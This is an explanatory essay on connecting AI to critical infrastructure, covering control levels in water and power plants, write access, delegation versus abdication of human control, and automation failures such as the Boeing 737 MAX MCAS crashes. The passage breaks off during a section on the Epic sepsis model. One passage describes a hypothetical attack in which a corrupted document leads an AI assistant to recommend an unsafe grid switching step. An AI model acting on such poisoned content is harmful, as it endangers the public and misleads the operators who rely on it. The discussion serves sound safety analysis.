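# Connecting AI to Critical Infrastructure: How Automation Fails and How People Keep the Ability to Intervene

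## How critical infrastructure is controlled and where AI is connected to it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or essential services. Power grids and waterworks are the usual examples, but governments define the category more broadly. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical infrastructure covers 11 sectors: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). These systems also depend on one another and run on old equipment, as Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, and they have little tolerance for failure.

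The organisations that run critical infrastructure are connecting AI to it, mostly to save energy and chemicals, spot failing equipment early and make up for staff shortages. The risk depends on the type of program, the part of the plant it reaches, and whether it can change anything there.

### From the sensor to the business network

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. A mistake in OT can open a dam gate or put the wrong amount of a chemical into drinking water. Engineers often describe OT with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels from 0 (the equipment) to 5 (the corporate network). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, use this model in their joint guidance on AI in OT.

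A drinking-water plant might disinfect with sodium hypochlorite, a liquid form of chlorine. An analyser downstream of the dosing point measures how much chlorine remains in the water. The analyser and the dosing pump are field devices, at Level 0. The analyser sends its reading as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer at Level 1, which compares it with the target (the "setpoint"). If the reading is 0.8 milligrams per litre and the setpoint is 1.0, the controller speeds up the pump slightly. It follows a rule that an engineer wrote in advance and uses no machine learning.

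At Level 2, the reading appears on an operator's screen, which is part of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. The operator can use the screen to follow the trend, change the setpoint or run the pump by hand. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of large US utilities, cites a figure of 93% for the share of North American water utilities with SCADA systems. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes a database, called a historian, that stores the reading alongside years of others. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, where staff use the same reading for compliance reports and chemical orders.

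Readings pass up through the levels, and commands pass down. The lower the level at which a program can issue commands, the fewer chances there are to catch its errors before they affect the water. A manager misled by a wrong figure in a Level 4 report may still question it, whereas a wrong setpoint entered at Level 2 starts to change the dose immediately.

### How much time a person has

Control tasks run at very different speeds, and the time available decides what a person can contribute. The boundaries below are rough.

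| Task | Time | In a power grid | In a water plant | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | A protective relay opens a breaker after a short circuit | A breaker cuts power to a shorted pump motor | Choose the limits beforehand, investigate afterwards |
| Regulation | Seconds | Generators adjust their output to hold the frequency steady | A controller trims the dosing pump | Watch the trend and switch to manual |
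| Dispatch | Minutes | Operators raise or lower the output of power stations | Operators choose which pumps to run | Check a proposal and approve or refuse it |
| Planning | Days | Schedulers match generation to forecast demand | Managers order chemicals and book repairs | Compare options and consult colleagues |

Sharma and Pursiainen accept fully automatic operation for millisecond load balancing, where people are too slow, provided that the design itself assures safety. CISA and ASD's ACSC caution, however, that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT), and that running them in the cloud can add delay.

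The number of decisions matters as much as the speed of each. Martha White is a co-founder of RLCore, a start-up that sells an AI controller for water plants. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, she says that people cannot sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes. An operator could easily judge one such change, but that schedule would require 288 a day.

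An error in a fast control loop can still take hours to cause harm. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and the point when harm can no longer be prevented. A chlorine controller reacts within seconds or minutes, but badly dosed water may sit in a storage tank for hours before it reaches a tap, which gives someone time to close a valve. A wrong switching operation on a loaded power grid may leave no time to intervene.

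### Which types of AI are in use, and at which level

Predictive machine learning uses patterns in past data to turn new measurements into a forecast or a label, such as a prediction that a pump is likely to fail within a month. It is the oldest of these types of AI in critical infrastructure. According to a 2024 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, infrastructure providers have relied on AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive machine learning at Levels 0 to 3. Some modern logic controllers run small pre-trained models that flag odd readings, and larger models analyse historian data to predict maintenance needs.

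Learned controllers go further and choose the setting. RLCore's product uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes an adjustment, observes the result and changes its later adjustments accordingly. It starts from a year or two of the plant's records and keeps adapting after installation, so by its second year the program differs somewhat from the one engineers tested in its first. It runs on top of the existing control system, at about Level 2. Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers, describes an AI application for wastewater aeration that runs on the plant controller, at Level 1.

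Large language models generate text in response to a prompt. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which is a drawback in equipment that engineers must be able to test. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that these models are used mainly at Levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. Both agencies advise against using them for safety decisions.

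An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools and carries out several steps without needing approval for each step. The two agencies place agents on the business network as well, but vendors are now bringing them closer to the equipment. In July, Emerson (2026), which makes control systems for power and water plants, announced five agents that work inside the operator's own control and alarm screens. One ranks alarms when hundreds arrive at once. Another works out why a steam turbine's start-up has stalled and suggests a remedy. Emerson says the agents analyse and recommend, while the operator stays in command.

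### Four kinds of connection

The damage an AI could do is hard to judge from its type alone, because it also depends on how the AI is connected to the plant. The chlorine dose illustrates the differences between the four main arrangements.

An AI program that only reads data receives a copy of the plant's measurements and sends nothing back, so it cannot alter the dose, but it can still do harm indirectly. If operators rely on it to spot failing analysers and it misses one, the failure may go unnoticed. Plant diagrams and settings stored in an outside system are also valuable to attackers, and a link that is labelled read-only but can physically carry data both ways gives an intruder a route into the plant. For that reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant.

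**Recommending an action.** The program proposes a chlorine dose and an operator decides whether to enter it. Too little chlorine lets pathogens survive and too much can make the water unsafe to drink, but a bad recommendation takes effect only if the operator follows it. This safeguard is weaker when the bad advice is plausible. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in a grid control room, where an attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant draws on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching step that looks like normal procedure, and a tired, rushed operator accepts it.

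When a program **acts unless a person objects**, it changes the chlorine dose itself and the operator can take over, so an error reaches the water before the operator can catch it. If the analyser fouls and reads low, the program adds chlorine, the reading barely moves, and the program adds more, while the operator's screen shows the same false number. An ordinary controller can make the same mistake, but an engineer can read its rule and work out how much chlorine it would add. This is much harder with a learned controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

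**When the program acts alone,** it changes the dose and nobody is assigned to watch it. Only the pump's physical limits and any separate safeguards at the plant can keep a mistake from reaching customers, and the first sign of trouble could be a laboratory sample taken the next day. The consequences depend as much on the process being controlled as on how much freedom the program has. A program with the same freedom over the air supply in a wastewater plant could send ammonia into a river, which is bad but does not call the safety of anyone's drinking water into question.

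Sharma and Pursiainen use a similar scale. In their "human-in-the-loop" mode, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. In "human-on-the-loop" mode, a supervisor can override the system, and in the fully automated mode, people have no routine role. Their fourth category, "human-in-command", means that people set the goals and limits, and it can be combined with any of the other three.

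The practical difference between these arrangements is write access, the ability to change settings or operate equipment. Systems that only read data or make recommendations do not need it, while the two arrangements in which the system acts do. A product's description does not show whether it has write access, because an installer can give an account with that access to a program meant only to make recommendations. In that case, the program is kept from acting only by how people customarily use it.

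### What operates and what vendors have announced

The best-documented recent deployment is in water treatment, where the system makes recommendations and operators decide whether to carry them out. Martinez, Registe and Rickermann (2025), in *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models in Full Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants*, describe 15 machine learning models at eight water and wastewater plants. The models are part of a system sold by Jacobs, the engineering firm that employs all three. Data leave each plant over a one-way connection. For the polymer that helps to squeeze water out of sludge, a neural network predicts how dry the sludge will be at a given dose, and an optimiser then searches for the smallest dose that keeps the solids between 26% and 28%. Other models cover disinfection, including the use of sodium hypochlorite. Jacobs estimated the savings at $1.5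 million. Operators carried out 54% of all recommendations, but the figure does not show whether they disagreed with the rest or were simply busy. According to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, recommendations in systems of this sort arrive on the operator's phone or tablet, often at shift change, and the operator accepts or declines them.

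There is weaker evidence for AI that controls equipment directly. Rockwell Automation reports that its aeration application cut airflow by as much as 31% without staff intervention, but the case study is undated and Rockwell sells the application. RLCore launched its product in 2026 and says that operators can always take over. It used a simulation to forecast savings of 15% to 20% for one new customer, but data from the plant was still two months away.

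RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* states that electricity grid operators have started using AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand. Dubai's state utility says that in 2025 it launched an AI controller that allows "autonomous turbine control" at its Jebel Ali power and desalination complex (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*). The utility's account does not explain what the controller may change or who can stop it. *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), by the head of the OT security company Dragos, mentions some early deployments of agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms, but names no sites.

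Much of the rest is still research. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI tools for grid operators in a test centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy has funded an "agentic grid engine" for local distribution networks, but a funding award is still far from use in a control room.

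### How widely AI has write access

Nobody seems to know. Surveys of AI adoption range from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds, largely because they count different things.

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, which predates ChatGPT, found that 12 of 49 large US water utilities (24%) had used AI in some form and that none had fully integrated it. Only 13% of the utilities contacted replied, and the usual margin of error for a sample this small is about 13 percentage points either way. By contrast, Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) puts the share of utilities "actively deploying AI at scale" at 62%. That figure combines utilities reporting "broad deployment across multiple sites" (45%) with those reporting "mature" deployment (17%). Cisco sells the networks that such deployments need, and it surveyed only firms with revenue above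 $100 million. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on a poll of 100 water professionals, describes AI adoption as "almost nonexistent", though the poll was about the upkeep of pipes and equipment.

The number of AI projects is a weak guide to where AI is connected, because many projects are ended early. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026) cites 107 initiatives led by water utilities in 2025. S&P Global found that energy companies and utilities had terminated 34% of the AI projects they began in the previous 12 months and successfully deployed 37%.

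None of these figures separates programs that only read from programs that also write. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) comes closest. It reports on a survey, sponsored by security vendors, about AI for cyber security rather than for running plants, and 5.0% of respondents had agents in production. More relevant here, only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Most of the others would have trouble answering a question about write access.

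Broad definitions of AI also make it harder to tell how many plants use it. CISA and ASD's ACSC count even fixed controller logic as a form of AI that does not learn, and by that definition almost every plant has had AI for decades. They also note that some OT devices now come with AI built in, which a manager answering a survey may not know. Surveys also miss staff use of unapproved tools, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI". In a survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), 49% of respondents said they had no policy on AI use.

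Regulators have begun to ask utilities directly about their use of AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on the AI they use, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned for a similar review, seeking details of each system, including the level of human oversight. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that his office knows the state's utilities use AI, but the extent is not public.

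## The difference between delegating a task and abdicating control

Write access determines what a program can do to a plant, and whether the owner was right to grant it depends on the conditions attached. An owner delegates when it gives a system a bounded task and remains able to monitor the system, stop it and answer for what it does. If the owner hands over authority and any of these four conditions is missing or exists only on paper, it has abdicated control.

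Writers on AI agents often use "delegation" loosely. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf, which would include an unconditional transfer. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside people's online accounts, is stricter. It requires permission to be explicit, specific to one task and revocable, and delegation that nobody can revoke begins to resemble handing over the account.

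### The four tests

Bounded scope means that someone has fixed in advance which equipment the system may operate, within what limits and for how long. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for software that manages permissions, describes authority that applies only while a condition holds, expires at a set time, needs the consent of several people, or passes down a chain of agents only to a limited depth. The framework concentrates on what an agent can access, because restricting everything an agent might do is much harder. In a water plant, giving an agent an account that can change only the chlorine dose limits it more firmly than instructing it to leave the valves alone. Firm limits matter more with agents, which work from vague instructions and so have more discretion over how they carry out a task, as *Babysitting AI Agents* points out.

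Monitoring requires a person who is watching the system and can tell when it is going wrong. Even an attentive operator cannot do this when the screen shows the same false reading the program relied on, as with the fouled chlorine analyser. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a further difficulty with chains of agents. If agent A passes work to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C, A may have no direct view of C. The paper proposes that B check C and vouch for the result, which works only if A can trust B's checks. An outside body could certify those checks.

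A means of stopping the system has to take effect within the intervention window and leave the equipment in a safe state, a condition, such as a closed valve, in which it can remain without causing harm. Some processes cannot stop. A water plant that switches off its dosing program still has to disinfect the water, so it needs a fallback, either simpler automation or manual operation. Commands already waiting to run can also cause problems. Under *Delegation Rights*, revoking an agent's authority must cancel its login credentials and halt pending automated actions.

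An answerable person has authority over the system, understands what it can do, and must explain and correct its mistakes.

The table applies these tests to four arrangements, none of which requires AI. Autopilots and protective relays are conventional automation, and a benefits system can run on fixed rules.

| Arrangement | Bounded scope | Monitoring | Means of stopping | Answerable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
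| Aircraft autopilot | Holds a height, heading or route | Pilots watch the instruments | Either pilot can disconnect it | The captain |
| Protective relay | Opens a breaker when a measurement passes a set limit | Engineers test it and read its records | None during a fault, but engineers can take it out of service | The utility's protection engineer |
| Benefits system with no appeal | Rules decide who receives money | Officials see totals and miss individual errors | Claimants have none | Nobody a claimant can reach |
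| Operator who approves every recommendation unread | The program may propose only certain changes | None in practice | A refuse button that nobody presses | The operator, in name |

Using an autopilot counts as delegation only while the crew keeps monitoring it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, recount how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for at least a day and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The system was conventional automation, with no AI. The crew could have taken over at any point, and the captain was accountable for the ship, but the monitoring had failed. Delegation can become abdication in this way even if nobody changes the equipment or decides to give up control.

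People control a protective relay through the limits they set and the tests they run, so using one is not abdication, even though nobody can intervene while it acts. A benefits system with no appeal may follow its rules exactly, but a claimant whose payment stops by mistake cannot find anyone with the power to restart it.

An operator who approves every recommendation without reading it has, in effect, given the program write access. The approval step then only delays the program's actions briefly and leaves the operator to take the blame if they go wrong. A high acceptance rate does not prove that operators are approving recommendations unread, since the recommendations may be good. A manager could check by putting an obviously wrong recommendation into a training exercise and seeing who accepts it.

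### What makes a person answerable

A company can name a responsible person for every system it owns and still have nobody who could have prevented an accident. Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if that person helped to cause it (the causal condition) and understood the situation well enough (the epistemic condition).

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge their own responsibility when software narrows their choices. In the experiment, 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations and had a few seconds to choose a response to each. Of the six actions on the screen, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The last situation ended in a crash whatever the participants chose. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for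 the crash than the others did, and reported less knowledge of the situation and a weaker sense of having caused the outcome. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice because refusing to act could not save the drone. An operator who can only accept an action or leave a fault untreated is in much the same position. The participants were not trained operators, and nothing real was at stake. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were.

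The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a fuller standard in 2018, largely in response to the debate over autonomous weapons. They argued that people have meaningful human control over a system only if it meets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its environment. A dosing program that saves chlorine by leaving pathogens alive fails this condition even if an operator is watching. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one of its designers or operators who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

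Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a relay can meet both. A nominal supervisor who has never understood the system does not satisfy the tracing condition. Tracking is harder to check, particularly in a learned controller, because engineers have to infer from its behaviour whether it will still respond to the right things when conditions change.

### Why a single scale misses abdication

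Engineers have long described automation as a ladder from manual to automatic. The best-known version comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. In its usual shortened form, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
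4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person.

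A relay operates at or near level 10 during a fault and is a clear case of delegation. A system whose operator approves everything unread is at level 5, yet that operator has abdicated. The scale measures how far the computer goes before it involves a person. It doesn't cover the limits on the task, whether the person is paying attention, whether the means of stopping works, or who answers for the result. A utility worried about a level 7 program could bring it down to level 5 by adding an approval button, but the plant would be no safer if operators pressed the button without reading what they were approving.

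A single number for a job's level of automation also hides differences between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a chlorine plant, an analyser might take the readings automatically and a program forecast demand, while an operator chooses the dose and a pump delivers it.

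Experimental evidence supports the division. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had people carry out a control task with different functions automated. While the automation worked normally, performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting the machine choose between options lowered people's workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly. The effect of more automation depended on which function was automated and whether the machine was working, so a single level of automation can't describe it.

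Automating an early function can also reduce a person's role in a later one. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers who mean to support a decision often automate it by accident. When software does the analysis and presents a recommendation, the person starts from the answer and works backwards to make sense of it. A diagram of the plant would show the operator making the decision, even though the software had done most of the reasoning. The researchers base their argument on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and they accept high automation where stakes are low or time is short.

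Four separate levels describe a plant better than a single level does, but an owner could specify all four and still have no way to stop the system.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Abdication is one of several ways in which people and automation can work badly together. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named four kinds of relationship between them, including use, misuse and disuse. Use is the decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. The grounding of the Royal Majesty is an example. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See cite the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

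False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a pump fails on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of failures but also goes off on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, the operator would hear roughly one real alarm and ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to a badly chosen setting, but will probably ignore the real one too.

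Abuse is closest to abdication. It occurs when designers automate functions and managers install the result without due regard for how people will then perform. The operator is left to do whatever the machine cannot. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described such jobs, in which operators had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Abuse can in turn encourage misuse and disuse, so an investigator who finds an inattentive operator also needs to look at who designed the job, because blaming the operator for misuse may leave the cause in place.

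### The argument in five premises

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people react so slowly that they can lose control of a fast machine even when they are able to switch it off. By the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it. He expected machines that learn to develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. If nobody can interrupt a machine in time, people have to be sure of its purpose before they start it. Wiener wrote that a war-gaming machine with the wrong rules for victory could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

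The argument against handing over control in every area extends this warning to institutions and connected systems. It rests on five premises, and evidence could disprove any of them.

1. Automated systems meet conditions that their designers did not foresee. Long operating records from many sites would refute this if they showed that failures almost always occurred in conditions the designers had listed and tested. The premise is weakest for a simple device with few inputs and strongest for a system that works in open surroundings or keeps learning.

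2. In connected systems, the resulting errors spread or repeat quickly. An error spreads when one component passes it to the next, and it repeats when many sites run the same faulty program. Incident investigations would count against this premise if they usually found that errors stayed where they began, or moved slowly enough for routine maintenance to catch them.

3. Supervisors often cannot correct these errors in time. To refute this, researchers would need to show that ordinary staff, with ordinary workloads and no advance warning, reliably catch rare faults within the intervention window. Success in a test where participants know that a fault is coming would not be enough.

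4. Institutions that have given up review let errors persist. A comparison of similar organisations could test this. If wrong decisions lasted no longer in those without appeals or independent checks, the premise would fail. It would also fail if automatic audits corrected mistakes as quickly as human review does.

5. Workable safeguards exist, but owners must design them in. This premise would fail if the safeguards did not work in real plants or cost more than the harm they prevented. In that case, the owner would have to choose between keeping the AI system out and accepting the risk. It would also fail if owners could add equally good safeguards cheaply after an accident, because they would then have little reason to settle the limits in advance.

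The premises describe what tends to happen, so a single counterexample does not refute them. Whether they hold also depends on the system. For a slow, isolated process, the first premise might hold and the second and third might not apply at all.

If all five hold, some of the harm from automation is avoidable, and owners should grant authority separately for each function. At the chlorine plant, the program could read every sensor and move the target between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. It could propose chemical orders for a manager to approve, but would have no access to the valves that send water to the town. After a year, the owner could widen, narrow or withdraw the range based on the program's record at that one function.

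The argument does not depend on automation making more mistakes than the people it replaces. Staff also meet conditions they did not foresee, and they get tired. The argument supports handing over a function if a controller performs it better than people do, even after counting the controller's rare failures. But good results with the chlorine dose do not show that the same program can be trusted with the valves.

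This conclusion does not require a person to approve every action. The five premises do not support that stronger requirement, and the slowness of supervisors counts against it. Requiring approval for a protective relay would defeat its purpose, because the relay has to act faster than a person can. An operator who had to approve every small change to a dose would probably stop reading the requests. In the drone experiment, the software improved people's accuracy only when it left them no real choice, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when the person adds so little.

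Having a person approve each action is most useful when decisions are few, slow and hard to reverse. A manager deciding whether to drain a reservoir has hours to study the recommendation and consult colleagues, and a drained reservoir cannot be refilled quickly.

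## Why automated systems fail outside the conditions they were designed for

An automated system relies on assumptions its designers made about its surroundings. The first premise is that real conditions eventually depart from those assumptions. The cause may be a wrong specification, a condition missing from the design or the training data, or a bad sensor reading that the system treats as true.

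A specification is wrong when a system can meet its target and still fail at its job. Suppose a chlorine controller has to keep the analyser's reading at 1.0 milligrams per litre. Killing pathogens depends on both the chlorine's concentration and how long it stays in contact with the water. If the pumps start pushing water through the plant twice as fast, the chlorine has less time to work, and disinfection gets worse even if the controller keeps the reading at 1.0.

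Conditions missing from the training data are a different problem. After a wildfire, rain might wash ash and soil into the reservoir, where the organic matter uses up chlorine. A controller trained on records from two uneventful years has no data on such water, but it will still produce a chlorine dose, usually without any sign that the dose is an extrapolation. A conventional controller may perform just as badly.

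A bad reading can cause harm even when the target is right and the water is normal. For example, a fouled analyser can lead a controller to add too much chlorine. A controller with a single analyser has nothing to compare the reading with. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or what they see and hear.

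### The Boeing 737 MAX

All three problems contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. The software involved followed fixed rules that engineers had written, with no machine learning.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to meet a rule on how the controls feel near a stall and to make the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots would need no simulator training. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

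The Boeing 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS took its input from only one of them, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight.

MCAS could also push the nose down repeatedly. A pilot could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, which reposition the stabiliser, but this reset MCAS, and it acted again if the sensor still read high five seconds later. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after low-speed flight tests. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to the end of its travel.

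Boeing's safety assessment followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. It also assumed that they would recognise a stabiliser moving by itself and fully correct it. Boeing therefore classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating did not require the company to trace the single failures that could activate MCAS. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than one, because they assumed the pilots would undo each in turn. The simulator tests covered a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and none reproduced a false sensor reading with all the warnings it would trigger.

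Three flights put these assumptions to the test.

| Flight | Sensor fault | MCAS activations | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Left sensor read 21 degrees too high | 12 before the crew found the remedy | Cut power to the electric trim after 3 minutes 40 seconds | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Same sensor, same error | More than 20 | Reversed most activations, then too few | All 189 on board died |
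| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees | 4 | Cut power to the trim, which later came back on | All 157 on board died |

The Lion Air fault began when a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor. On the next flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. According to the House Transportation Committee's report, the captain logged several warnings after landing but did not mention those switches. The next morning's crew therefore did not know the remedy. They did not know about MCAS either, because Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of the pilots' manual.

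On flight 610, a stall warning shook the captain's controls from take-off, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. Pulling back normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had made that function inactive whenever MCAS was operating. The stabiliser kept moving for about ten seconds before he used the trim switches. He then held the aircraft roughly level for several minutes by reversing one activation after another, while the first officer searched a checklist for a different fault. After the captain handed over control, the first officer made shorter corrections, and within about a minute the aircraft was in a dive that neither pilot could stop. It hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited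 representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737* (2019).

Before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, pilots had received a bulletin about the fault. The crew cut power to the trim, so the third MCAS command had no effect. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and once the power was back on, MCAS activated a fourth time and pushed the nose down again. The pilots pulled on their columns with up to 110 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that US rules allow for a short effort with both hands.

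The three-second assumption failed because the Lion Air captain responded quickly to the heavy control column he could feel, but not to its cause. Identifying the cause took much longer, and even the crew that survived needed more than three and a half minutes and the help of a third pilot. The House Transportation Committee's report also describes a 10-second scenario that a Boeing test pilot judged "catastrophic".

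The Lion Air crash had other causes besides poor design. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors and regarded Boeing as the catalyst for the events. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is harsher about the company's motives, but the sequence of activations comes from the flight recorders. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations did not prevent a design in which one failed sensor could bring down an aircraft.

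The case supports the first premise, but the premise needs careful wording because designers can consider a condition without ever testing the system in it. Boeing's engineers knew that sensors fail, and they had considered repeated activations. They failed to foresee how a false reading, a confusing set of warnings and repeated movements would combine in a real cockpit.

The remedy was fairly simple. The FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the MAX could return to service, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. Boeing says it redesigned how the sensors work with the software.

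### When the data stop matching the world

A learned model has an additional weakness because its rules come from past data. The data it receives in use can differ from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. The difference can develop slowly, as pumps wear and towns grow, or within a week. CISA and ASD's ACSC call the resulting loss of accuracy "model drift" and warn that a change to a plant's own production process can cause it.

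The lockdowns of 2020 suddenly changed electricity demand. Grid operators forecast demand a day or so ahead to decide which power stations to run. Their models, from statistical curves to neural networks, learn how demand varies with the weather, the hour and the day of the week. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* reported that full lockdowns had cut demand by 20% or more in several countries, and that for weeks the daily pattern had resembled a Sunday's. A model given the temperature and date for a cold Tuesday in March predicted the demand of a normal working day, because its data did not show that offices were shut.

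Forecasters dealt with this in two main ways. One was to make the model learn faster. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) started with a model that adds up the separate effects of temperature, time and recent demand. They then applied a Kalman filter, which compares each forecast with the demand that follows and adjusts the weight of each effect, making larger corrections after larger errors. The adapted models made much smaller errors than the originals and did not need an input marking the start of lockdown.

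The other way was to supply the missing information. In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) added data on how much people moved around, as a stand-in for economic activity. No single region had many weeks of lockdown data, so they trained a shared model on several regions in the United States and Europe. In simulations, it outperformed conventional forecasts by more than a factor of three.

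Both methods depended on conditions that a safety system may not have. Grid operators measure actual demand continuously, so they discover a forecasting error within hours. An overestimate mostly wastes money on unneeded power stations, and operators can correct the next day's plan. The faster method also carries a risk, because the model will adapt quickly to false readings from a faulty meter as well as to real changes.

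### The Epic sepsis model

In a hospital, finding out whether a prediction was right takes longer and is harder. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat within hours. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. The first version used a form of regression, a simple type of machine learning, and was built on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published much about how well it worked.

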